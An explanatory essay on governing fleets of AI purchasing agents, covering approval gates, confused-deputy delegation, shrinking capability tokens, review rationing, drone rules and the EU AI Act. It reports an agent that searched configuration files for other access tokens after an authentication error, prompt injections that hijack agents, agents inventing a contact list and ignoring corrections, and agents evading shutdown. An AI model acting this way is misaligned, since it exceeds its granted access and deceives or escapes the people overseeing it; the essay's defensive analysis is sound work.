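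Some repairs avoid the allocation problem altogether. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes a method that attaches the limit to the invoice rather than the agent. The system accepts only one payment process for each invoice number, so it doesn't matter how many copies of an agent try to pay the invoice. The purchasing department could similarly number each stock shortage and accept one order per number. Nobody has to choose between agents, because the extra orders are duplicates the company never wanted. This method doesn't help when 100 agents have 100 genuine needs and one supplier can meet them all.

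Using a single gate also creates a risk, because every agent depends on it. If it fails, the company has to stop every agent or let them all run without it. Kaptein and colleagues regard stopping as the only acceptable default where regulators require the guarantee. Stopping a department of 500 agents holds up 1,000 orders an hour. A backup gate would help, but it has to share the first gate's running total, because two gates that each enforce their own $50,000 cap allow $100,000 in total.

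A single approval gate can't provide some assurances, however it is repaired. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at the bank Santander, expect their system of collective controls to help only if all important actions pass through an enforcement point, the bank can measure the collective limit, and it can respond before serious harm occurs. Where these conditions aren't met, they recommend narrowing the system or rejecting it for that use. They have simulated how it might work but haven't tested it in a working bank.

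The hardest requirement to satisfy is probably that the company can measure the limit. Huang cites a proposal from Google DeepMind that nobody should assign a task unless its outcome can be verified automatically. Totals per supplier can be verified this way, but a company can't set up a count in advance for everything that might go wrong when many agents act together. Forty agents that each choose the cheapest supplier may leave the company dependent on factories in one region that floods. The gate could cap that region's share of orders, but only if somebody had thought to record where the factories were.

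## Agents that delegate and agents of several organisations

One gate can cover all the purchasing agents only while a single authority enforces its rule. The company can lose that authority when one agent passes work to another, which treats the request as if it came from the buyer. It can also lose authority when suppliers start using agents that the company doesn't control.

### Instructions that look like approvals

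A language model receives its task as text, and ordinary text does not prove who wrote it. When a coordinating agent starts a second agent, or *sub-agent*, the coordinating agent's instruction appears where a user's message would normally be. Anthropic points out that the task then looks fully authorised from the sub-agent's position, even if the coordinating agent chose it without asking anyone.

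Security engineers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*. It uses its own permissions on behalf of somebody who lacks them. The name comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to the directory holding a computer's billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Reid and colleagues think language models are particularly susceptible, because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction.

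In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier can refuse a handoff before the sub-agent starts, while the task is still recognisable as the delegating agent's own choice. The sub-agent's actions then go through the same checks as any others. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history of actions in case a hostile file or web page hijacked it. If something looks wrong, the coordinating agent still receives the results, but with a security warning in front of them.

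The return check is much weaker than the outgoing one because it only adds a warning, which is more text for a model to process. Discarding flagged results would waste a lot of work whenever the alarm was false, and the coordinating agent's later actions still have to pass the classifier. But if a sub-agent returns a bad recommendation based on a supplier's doctored price list, the order that follows may look normal.

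### One approval, three agents

In this invented example, a buyer approves 40 boxes of gloves for at most $1,000. A coordinating agent passes the job to a sourcing agent, which finds a supplier and passes it to an ordering agent. The coordinating agent finds a bulk discount and asks for 400 boxes at $9,000 instead. The department's gate accepts any order under $10,000 from a listed supplier.

The table shows what happens to the approval under three schemes. In the last one, the buyer's click creates a *capability*, an unforgeable token that gives whoever presents it a specific permission. An agent can add limits to the token before passing it on, but it can't remove any.

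| Step | Instructions only | A classifier at each handoff | Authority that can only shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer approves | A message asks for forty boxes | A message asks for forty boxes | A token allows forty boxes and $1,000 |
| Coordinating agent to sourcing agent | The instruction asks for 400 | The classifier sees both numbers and should refuse | The instruction asks for 400, but the token allows forty |
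| Sourcing agent to ordering agent | The instruction asks for 400 | If the first check failed, both numbers are now 400 | The token now also names one supplier |
| Ordering system | Accepts the order | Accepts the order if the first check failed | Rejects the order |

The second handoff check adds little here, because the sourcing agent has received a request for 400 boxes and passes it on accurately. Suppose each check has a 17% chance of missing the problem, which was the classifier's miss rate on real overreach in March. If both checks included the buyer's words and their errors were independent, about 3% of such orders would get through. If only the first check included those words, about 17% would still get through.

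Small changes are even harder to catch. The coordinating agent might raise an order from forty boxes to sixty to fill a carton, and the sourcing agent might raise it from sixty to ninety to get free delivery. Each change could seem sensible, but together they more than double the order. Sending the buyer's original request down the whole chain would help. Reid and colleagues found that some tightly scoped systems in industry already pass on the full original context.

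With a token, the wording matters much less. If *A*₀ is the set of orders the buyer approved, and each handoff adds limits, the sets can only get smaller:

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀

The ordering system checks the final order against *A*₂, so a misleading instruction can't enlarge what the buyer allowed.

The *macaroon*, a design from 2014, is one way to build such a token. The ordering system issues the token with a code calculated from a secret key. To add a limit, an agent calculates a new code from the old code and the text of the limit, and passes on only the new code. The ordering system can repeat the calculation because it has the key. The next agent can't recover the old code from the new one, so it can't remove the limit.

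Many online services use OAuth to let a program act for a user. A 2020 extension lets the program exchange one token for another, which can name both the user and the program acting for them. A supplier's website could then distinguish an order by the buyer from an order by the buyer's agent. But the extension leaves the server that issues the new token to decide whether it carries less authority than the original.

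### Where shrinking authority falls short

Reducing what each token permits doesn't limit the total. If the coordinating agent gives copies of a forty-box token to two ordering agents, they can buy eighty boxes between them. The ordering system can prevent this by numbering every approval and accepting each number only once, which again requires a shared record.

The scheme also fails if agents have or can find other keys. An ordering agent that keeps a general key for any purchase under $10,000 can still act as a confused deputy. In an incident from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Narrowing the token it already held would not have prevented this.

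Someone also has to write the limits. A buyer who approves "restock the gloves" has not specified a quantity, and if a model fills one in, any mistake it makes becomes part of the token. Tight limits avoid this but send more questions back to the buyer, including questions about offers the buyer might have welcomed, such as a bulk discount.

Approvals can change while agents are working. Reid and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent with authority to spend up to $20,000 on servers. After negotiations began, the person in charge realised the limit should have been $10,000 and lowered it. The agent had checked its authority only at the start, so it closed a deal above the new limit. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every privileged action. Checking only the agent's token could lead to the same mistake, because the token's limits stay valid until it expires.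 The ordering system also needs to look up whether the buyer has withdrawn the approval.

If someone shuts down the coordinating agent in a chain, its sub-agents may keep running unnoticed. Reid and colleagues' remedies include a shutdown signal that passes down the chain, time limits on each agent, and caps on how many can run. Tokens that expire quickly would also help, because an abandoned agent would soon be unable to buy anything.

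All these repairs require the company to control the ordering system and every key that works with it, but the company has no such control over a supplier's agents.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia sort systems of agents into tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. An organisation's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, regardless of how capable they are. Each tier is also subject to the failures of the one before.

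| Tier | Common authority | Some of the failures | Some of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Misread handoffs, errors that spread, agreement on a wrong answer, leaked data | Fixed message formats, varied models, checks of the final result, narrowed permissions |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules | Terms with two meanings, deceptive bargaining, price collusion, unauthorised deals | Shared definitions, signed logs, joint tests, cooling-off periods, automatic halts |
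| Open environments | None, though some agents follow voluntary standards | Fake identities, poisoned public tools, agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown | Narrow tasks, distrust of every counterparty, spending caps, voluntary identity standards |

Singular governance gives an organisation the power to correct its agents, but someone still has to notice the failure. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment with agents in a shared digital environment, were organising an event. One invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents ran on models from different companies, but this did not prevent the error from spreading. Narrower permissions probably wouldn't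 have helped either, since letting agents create files is harmless.

The evidence for the federated tier comes mostly from simulations and older kinds of software. The software company Pactum already supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but the suppliers still use human negotiators. Reid and colleagues present negotiation between two companies' agents as a near-term extension of such systems.

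Fake identities and planted instructions have already appeared among agents in open environments, though not in ordinary business. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. A separate assessment counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents. A purchasing agent that reads supplier reviews on public forums could encounter both problems, and the fake identities might be harder to detect.

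### What the buyer's gate can govern

If the glove supplier replaces its sales clerk with an agent, the purchasing department's agents will be dealing with an agent outside the company's authority, even though the department has changed nothing. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may wrongly treat such a system as singular because they built it to deal with a person.

The gate can still reject an unlisted supplier, an excessive price or an order for too many boxes, whatever the seller's agent writes. It can also control which company data is sent with the order.

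However, the company may be able to commit itself without placing an order through the gate. If its agent writes "we'll take 400 boxes at that price", the seller's agent may treat the message as an order and ship the gloves. Anthropic tells investors in the filing for its public share offering, quoted by Blycha and colleagues, that it is unclear whether, and when, an agent's actions bind the business that deployed it. The company could ask the supplier to honour only orders that carry a number from the ordering system, but the supplier would have to agree.

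The two sides can also interpret a valid order differently. The buyer's agent may read "delivery by Friday" as the day the gloves arrive, and the seller's agent as the day they leave the warehouse. Each company's log would show a correct transaction. If the buyer then wants to cancel, it can revoke its own agent's authority, but it can't make the seller take back goods already on a lorry.

The gate also has no control over how sellers set their prices. Pricing agents can settle on high prices by watching one another, without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after algorithmic pricing arrived, though those algorithms were not language models.

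Suppose a box of gloves costs suppliers $20 and usually sells for $25. A 36% increase in the $5 margin raises the price to $26.80. A gate that rejects prices more than 10% above the usual price would let this through, and after a few months $26.80 would be the usual price. Detecting the pattern requires data from many sellers, which a marketplace may have but a single buyer usually doesn't.

The third claim therefore holds for the company's own orders, as long as the gate covers every way its agents can make a commitment, but it doesn't hold for the trade as a whole, however good the gate is.

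### Proposals for a common authority

Shared platform rules are the most familiar proposal. A marketplace can define what counts as an order, require a standard message format, delay large deals and suspend sellers whose prices move together. Marketplaces already set terms for automated pricing, but environments for testing several companies' agents together are still in development.

The main objection is that the platform's rules don't apply outside it. The security company Zenity Labs showed how a planted instruction could make an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's Telegram bot. A buyer can block this by limiting its agents to listed channels, but the platform can't do so for every participant. A platform that earns a percentage of each sale may also be slow to act against high prices.

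With agent identity, each side would at least know whom it is dealing with. Payment companies have made the most progress. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things, and the merchant and the banks can recognise that an agent made the purchase. Reid and colleagues report that Visa and Stripe launched similar systems over the same period. More general standards for digital credentials are mature, but agents have no widely trusted issuer comparable to Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult when its issuer isn't in contact with everyone who might check it. Short expiry dates help, but they work poorly for long-running agents.

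Even with a perfect identity system, we would know little about what an agent might do. Once verified, a supplier's agent can still bargain deceptively and a buyer's agent can still exceed its budget. Verification makes it easier to find someone to complain to afterwards, which may be enough for a purchase of gloves but is less useful for irreversible harm.

Another approach assigns responsibility to the operator of the coordinating layer, the software that divides a task and passes it between agents. This operator is often in the best position to check handoffs, narrow permissions and keep a record of the whole chain. Within the purchasing department, the rule would change little, because the company already runs the coordinating agent and owns the results. The rule is still only a proposal for general use between companies.

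It works less well when the buyer's and seller's agents negotiate directly, because each company runs its own coordinating layer and neither controls the exchange. Even a shared operator might be unable to inspect the agents it connects. Holding that operator responsible for everything could create another moral crumple zone, where blame falls on a party that had little power to prevent the harm.

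The most ambitious proposal is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which Blycha and colleagues would build legal limits into the infrastructure that agents use. Their example is a payment between a bank's agent and a corporate customer's agent. The bank and the customer keep their spending limits and credit agreement in documents and separate systems that neither agent can read while acting. The agents' access keys show only that the agents may connect and which technical operations they may perform.

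Under AULA, a public registry would link every agent to a responsible person or company. Contracts and internal limits would include clauses that software can evaluate. Before each governed act, a component called the *legal interlock* would apply those clauses and allow the act, deny it, escalate it or forward it for a decision elsewhere. The agent would carry a signed credential that other companies could verify. It could not delegate more authority than it had, so the shrinking token would work across companies too.

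Software would compare both sides' records after most transactions, which could reveal that they had applied different versions of a contract. For riskier transactions, the contract could require both interlocks to agree beforehand. Blycha and colleagues liken this requirement to a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. Except in an emergency, a commander had to match his half of the tally with the ruler's before mobilising fifty or more armoured troops.

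The main objection to AULA is how much it requires before it can work. Governments would have to set up registries, companies would have to rewrite their contracts, and enough of their trading partners would have to join. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction in harm would grow with the share of participants registered. Participants could refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but they couldn't govern it. Applying clauses about standards such as candour would also require judging meaning, which brings back the errors of automated reviewers. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations to compare AULA with existing controls but have published no results.

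In the meantime, a company can limit how its agents deal with other organisations. The purchasing agents could accept prices from suppliers only in a fixed format, treat any other text as untrusted, and make commitments only through the ordering system. The company would keep control over its own orders, but its agents could no longer negotiate freely with suppliers.

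## Where human decisions are kept, and what the law asks of them

Most designs that combine structural constraints with human approval use the constraints to rule out some actions for every agent, and have people decide some of what remains. For example, a purchasing department that restricts its agents to listed suppliers and caps their spending still has to decide which orders a buyer reviews. People also set the constraints, which may be more important than deciding on individual actions.

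In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind for work such as keeping satellites from colliding, where mistakes can destroy expensive hardware. AI models propose actions, a rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits before it can run, and a tested physical model makes the final check. People set the goals and limits, approve consequential actions and can override the system. The system comes from the researchers' own company, MSBAI, and the results they highlight concern engineering performance rather than how well people review the proposals.

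The design in *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) moves people further from individual decisions. A separate model scores each proposed action for safety and estimates how uncertain that score is. The gate blocks actions that score badly and allows those that score well, though auditors may review an allowed action later. It holds an action if the score is too uncertain or too few similar cases have been checked before.

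Malomgré and Simoens give the example of a hospital assistant that drafts a reply to a patient who reports a possible side effect and asks whether to keep taking a medicine. The gate holds the draft because the hospital has checked few answers of that type. Software agents can do much of the routine checking, while people decide on norms, thresholds, escalation rules and the release of new versions. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that they can't yet show evidence for every use they propose.

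A decision about a rule deserves far more time than a decision about a single order. Five hundred purchasing agents place about 160,000 orders a month, and the supplier list applies to every order. A buyer who spends an hour on the list instead of the queue reviews 30 fewer orders.

### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

The most common way to ration review is to send people only the actions that could do serious or lasting damage. Reid and colleagues recommend automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions. They would keep human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external or novel, or where confidence is low. The purchasing department might sort its orders like this:

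| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | Gloves from the usual supplier: the rule decides | A small custom print run: the rule decides, with a cap on the total |
| **Serious harm** | A large order that the supplier will take back: the rule decides and alerts a buyer | A large deposit to a new supplier: a buyer approves first |

If 500 agents place 1,000 orders an hour, one buyer who stays below 70% of capacity can judge 21 of those orders, so the bottom right cell can hold only about 2% of orders. If it holds 5%, the department needs three buyers.

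The weakness of this method is that a rule sorts the orders, so nobody reviews an order placed in the wrong cell. Risk labels are also debatable, as the disagreement between the three roles in Turan's simulation showed.

A company can often make an action reversible instead of reviewing it. The ordering system could wait an hour before it sends each order to the supplier, so that a buyer or a second check can still cancel it. Keeping deleted records for 30 days works the same way. These delays are structural constraints, and they take much less work than having a person approve each action, though they don't help if nobody notices the mistake in time.

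### Plans and batches

A buyer can also approve an agent's plan instead of its individual orders. Suppose each agent submits a weekly plan covering its 80 orders. If the buyer spends 20 minutes on each plan, that replaces 160 minutes of reviewing the orders separately. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that people may engage with plans more closely.

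Risk assessors often refuse to authorise a general-purpose agent because nobody can list everything it might do. Reid and colleagues mention plan approval as a possible answer, since a plan would give assessors something specific to assess.

The approval achieves little if the agent then departs from the plan. The company can prevent this by making the approved plan a constraint, so that the ordering system rejects any supplier, quantity or price outside it. A person then judges the plan once and software applies that judgement 80 times, but a fault in the plan can now affect a whole week of orders.

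Approving similar orders in batches saves a modest amount of time because the buyer recalls the context only once. If that takes half a minute of each two-minute review, a batch of 20 orders takes 30.5 minutes instead of 40. To save much more, the buyer would have to stop reading individual orders. Batches are more useful for showing related orders side by side, which gives the buyer a chance to notice when two agents have each ordered the same year's supply of gloves. However, orders have to wait while the batch fills up.

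### Checking a sample afterwards

Sampling is useful for learning how often agents go wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 completed orders are bad and a buyer checks some of the 1,000 at random. The chance that the first order checked is good is 990/1,000, the chance that the next is also good is 989/999, and so on:

chance of finding no bad order = 990/1,000 × 989/999 × 988/998 × …

with one fraction for each order checked. The product first falls below 5% at 258 orders. The buyer therefore has to check 258 of the 1,000, or about a quarter, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten bad orders.

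| Bad orders in 1,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 50 | 57 |

The calculation assumes the buyer recognises every bad order in the sample. If the buyer recognises only half of them, the number of checks needed to find ten bad orders rises to more than 500.

Sampling still works well as the number of orders grows. If the department places 100,000 orders and 1% are still bad, 298 checks give the same 95% chance of finding at least one bad order. The number of checks needed depends mainly on how common bad orders are, and hardly at all on how many agents place orders.

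However, sampling after the fact prevents none of the ten bad orders in the first 1,000, because they have all gone out by the time the buyer looks. A sample of 258 contains two or three of them on average, and the others stay hidden unless the buyer uses these to search for more. Sampling suits faults that repeat and the company can reverse. It does very little against a single disastrous action, because finding one bad order in 1,000 takes nearly as much work as checking them all.

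The methods differ greatly in what they cost. With the invented figures used so far, 1,000 orders need the following amounts of review:

| Method | Hours of review | What gets through if the reviewer misses a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Every order | 33.3 | One bad order |
| Batches of 20 | 25.4 | Up to 20 orders |
| A random sample of 258 | 8.6 | The orders have already gone out |
| Weekly plans of 80 orders | 4.2 | Up to 80 orders |
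| Only the riskiest 2% | 0.7 | One bad order, and nobody sees the other 98% |

At the hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, reviewing everything costs $1,000 and reviewing the riskiest 2% costs $20.

### How soon to look again

Agents that work well in January may work less well by June because prices, suppliers or the tasks themselves have changed. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives how long a system can run before a person has to step in. Quality here is the share of outputs that are right:

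time until intervention = (best achievable quality − required quality − loss from complexity) / loss of quality per unit of time

The top line is a buffer, the amount of quality the system can lose before it becomes unacceptable. The loss from complexity reflects how many choices the agents make, such as which tool to use. In a reconstructed software project with 2,400 items, Azevedo estimates a best achievable quality of 0.86 and a required quality of 0.75. The loss from complexity is 0.046, which leaves a buffer of 0.064. If quality falls by 0.012 per time unit, the buffer lasts about 5.3 units.

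A company should probably intervene earlier than the time the formula gives. That time is an average, and in this kind of model, quality falls below the required level before then in more than half of cases. The formula's times were also about 20% too long in the simulations. All the tests used simulated data or the one reconstructed project, so nobody yet knows how well the formula predicts the decline of real agents.

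Suppose the purchasing agents get 99% of orders right, the department requires 97%, and quality falls by half a percentage point a month. Ignoring complexity, the buffer lasts four months. But to distinguish a half-point monthly drop from chance variation, buyers would need to check about 4,000 orders each month, which takes 133 hours. A company may find it cheaper to review more often than the formula requires than to estimate the decline precisely. A new model can also change quality suddenly, which a formula for gradual decline doesn't cover.

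The measurement has to use the agents' original proposals. If buyers correct mistakes before the company records the results, the agents look better than they are. Azevedo calls this *masking*. In the reconstructed project, the reviewing stage was right 62% of the time before correction and 90% after. A manager who saw only the 90% figure might cut the checking that raised accuracy to that level.

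Weak agents also leave little room to reduce human review. In one of Azevedo's examples, the agents are right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of the errors they look at, and the target is 80%. Reviewers have to check about 85% of all outputs, and choosing a small sample more cleverly would not reach the target.

### A limit on each reviewer's load

All these methods can still send people more requests than they can judge. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to set a maximum load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. If requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

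In the purchasing department, the limit might be 21 orders per buyer per hour. When the twenty-second arrives, the gate could pause the agents whose stockrooms are fullest. Software can count requests and pause agents even if nobody notices that a buyer is overloaded, so a structural constraint protects the buyers' attention, which the rest of the oversight depends on. It also makes the shortage of reviewers visible, because a manager who wants the agents running again has to hire someone or change the rules.

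The number should come from measurement. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agent. These measures don't show whether reviewers are catching mistakes. For example, a buyer can keep an order open for two minutes while answering the phone. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend planting errors with known correct answers or replaying past near misses. They suggest having people judge real past cases with plenty of time, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under normal load.

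A test with planted errors needs a fairly large number of them. If buyers catch 30 of 50 planted orders, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. The test may also overstate that rate, because 50 planted orders among 5,000 would double a 1% rate of bad orders, which weakens the low-prevalence effect. The ordering system must also stop every planted order that a buyer approves, or the test will lead to real purchases of the wrong gloves.

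Reid and colleagues would also reserve a proportion of decisions for people to make, to keep up their skill and engagement. Those decisions use reviewer capacity too, and a company short of reviewers will be tempted to drop the reserved decisions first.

### A fixed number of machines per person

Lawmakers have to decide how much of this to leave to organisations. The simplest legal approach fixes a ratio of machines to people. Under the US rules for small drones, nobody may operate more than one drone at a time (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The same limit applies to the pilot in command and the *visual observer*, who watches the aircraft and the surrounding airspace, so a person can't get round the rule by letting two drones fly themselves and only watching them. Operators can apply for a waiver, according to a research report on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) website.

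An inspector can check such a rule by counting pilots and drones. But the required ratio is the same no matter how much help a drone needs, which depends heavily on its automation. A structural safeguard alone would not satisfy the rule, so a drone that software confines to an empty field still needs its own pilot unless the FAA grants a waiver.

The FAA has proposed a different approach for drones that fly beyond their operator's line of sight. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the proposal as saying that the industry increasingly relies on technology, rather than human intervention, for safe flight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the agency would judge case by case any proposal to fly several drones. DRONELIFE (2025) reported that a company with a permit for lower-risk work could fly up to 100 delivery drones at once, or 25 for purposes such as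 farming and surveying. These caps apply to each company and don't limit how many drones one person may watch. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which involves a more thorough review.

Certified operators would have to appoint an *operations supervisor*, responsible for overall safety, and *flight coordinators*, who oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. *Part 108 Explained*, by Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, says flight coordinators can monitor several drones at once but have only limited access to the controls. DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry groups objected to the bar on manual control.

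This proposal would rely much more on structural safeguards, but a certified operator would still need people who can intervene. It is less clear what a coordinator could usefully do in an emergency. Limited controls prevent helpful interventions as well as clumsy ones, and Bainbridge's plant operators show how hard it is to take over suddenly from automation.

The proposal is not yet law. The FAA published it on 7 August 2025, and Congress gave the agency 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to issue a final rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July 2026. Large changes seem unlikely, because the Department of Transportation's chief of staff said that the published proposal is "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

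### A duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets no ratio. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". The people who oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
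- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

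These provisions cover several of the limits discussed earlier, including understanding, information and authority, but cover attention less fully. Under the Act, one person could oversee 500 agents if they could still monitor them properly, but the Act doesn't specify when proper monitoring is no longer possible. The duty on automation bias is also weak, since experiments found that instructions don't prevent the bias. Green's doubts about human oversight of government algorithms apply here too.

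Structural safeguards alone would not satisfy Article 14. Oversight measures may be built into the system, but their purpose is to let people oversee it. A read-only credential would reduce the risk and might justify less oversight, but a system that nobody could understand or stop would still breach the duty. Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Someone who monitors the system and has the right information and a working stop button may be enough.

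The law generally requires that people be able to oversee a system, without setting how many must review each decision. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, is the exception. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this for police and border work where it would be disproportionate. The requirement doubles the amount of review, but two people who look at the same pair of photographs may make the same mistake.

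These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly beforehand, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that orders gloves would normally fall outside both groups, while one that sorts job applications would probably fall within the first.

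### Checkpoints that depend on risk

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. It starts with structural constraints, advising organisations to limit an agent's tools, data and permissions before they deploy it. They should then define checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions, particularly high-stakes or irreversible ones such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. The framework also warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight is working.

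A purely structural safeguard would largely satisfy this advice for low-risk actions. For example, the purchasing department could let its agents order gloves under a cap without asking anyone. But such a safeguard would not satisfy the advice for actions at a checkpoint, even if a rule made fewer mistakes than a buyer.

This approach suits people's limited capacity for review better than a ratio or a general duty does, because it concentrates their attention where a mistake would matter most. It also leaves the most difficult decision, how to define "high-stakes", to the organisation, which has a financial reason to define it narrowly. If every payment counts as irreversible, for example, the purchasing department must again review all 1,000 orders an hour. An inspector can count drones and test a stop button, but would need to know a company's business well to dispute where it put its checkpoints.

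### Reasons to keep a person where a rule does better

Those who defend human decisions do so for reasons besides catching mistakes. If catching mistakes were the only reason, a company should replace people wherever a rule catches more. The other reasons matter little for glove orders but a great deal when a decision affects someone's job, credit or liberty.

Legitimacy is the broadest reason for keeping decisions with people. People may accept an unwelcome decision more readily from someone with recognised authority who has considered their case. A judge who sends a defendant to prison uses a power that the public has given to judges, and a program would not have that power even if it were more accurate. But legitimacy doesn't always require a person to decide each case. Tax tables apply to millions of people without individual review, and most people accept them because a legislature made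 the rules. The argument therefore supports human control of rules at least as strongly as it supports human review of cases.

Contestability means that somebody affected by a decision can challenge it and get a real answer. This matters because a system can apply a rule perfectly and still be wrong about a case that nobody imagined when the rule was written. EU data protection law already gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result after certain significant decisions made solely by automated means. Contestability usually requires a person only after the decision. Reviewing disputed cases takes much less work than approving every decision, but people who don't know that a decision was automated, or can't afford to argue, may never dispute it. Appeals also come too late to prevent irreversible harm.

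The remaining reason is that somebody should answer for the result, and an automated reviewer can't. Reid and colleagues point out that even an agent that earned trust gradually, as an apprentice does, would not be accountable the way an apprentice is. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart under the airspace management system that the FAA introduced in September 2026, which uses AI to support them.

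### The person who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that naming a responsible person can have the opposite effect. She coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Passi and Singh use. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) explains that a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it by leaving the operator with the blame.

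Elish discusses the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, and the operators misread the state of the reactor. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. In both cases, people made serious mistakes that the design of the system had made more likely. Elish argues that responsibility tends to stay with the operator even after automation has taken over much of the control.

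An approval gate seems well suited to producing this result. It records the name of the buyer who clicked "approve", but usually not that 60 other orders were waiting. The company can then present the buyer as the person who decided, though somebody else chose the number of agents, the design of the screen and the time allowed for each order.

Elish's cases show how blame can move to the operator, but a few accidents chosen to illustrate a pattern can't show how often this happens. The argument also doesn't establish that removing people would be better. If nobody approved the orders, the company might blame the software supplier, the supplier might blame the company that wrote the prompt, and a person harmed by the decision could have nobody to hold responsible.

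The argument does count strongly against keeping a reviewer only to have a name on the form. A person can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if they had the time, information and knowledge to judge it and the authority to refuse. Where a company can't provide these, responsibility belongs with whoever set up the arrangement. The proposed drone rule moves in this direction by shifting responsibility from individual pilots to the organisation that operates the aircraft (Badgi, 2026, *Beyond Line of Sight*).

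Recording reviewers' workloads would help apply this. If the gate logged how many requests each buyer had and how long each one stayed open, a buyer accused of approving a bad order could show that it arrived in the same hour as 60 others. The company would then have to explain why it had let so many agents run.
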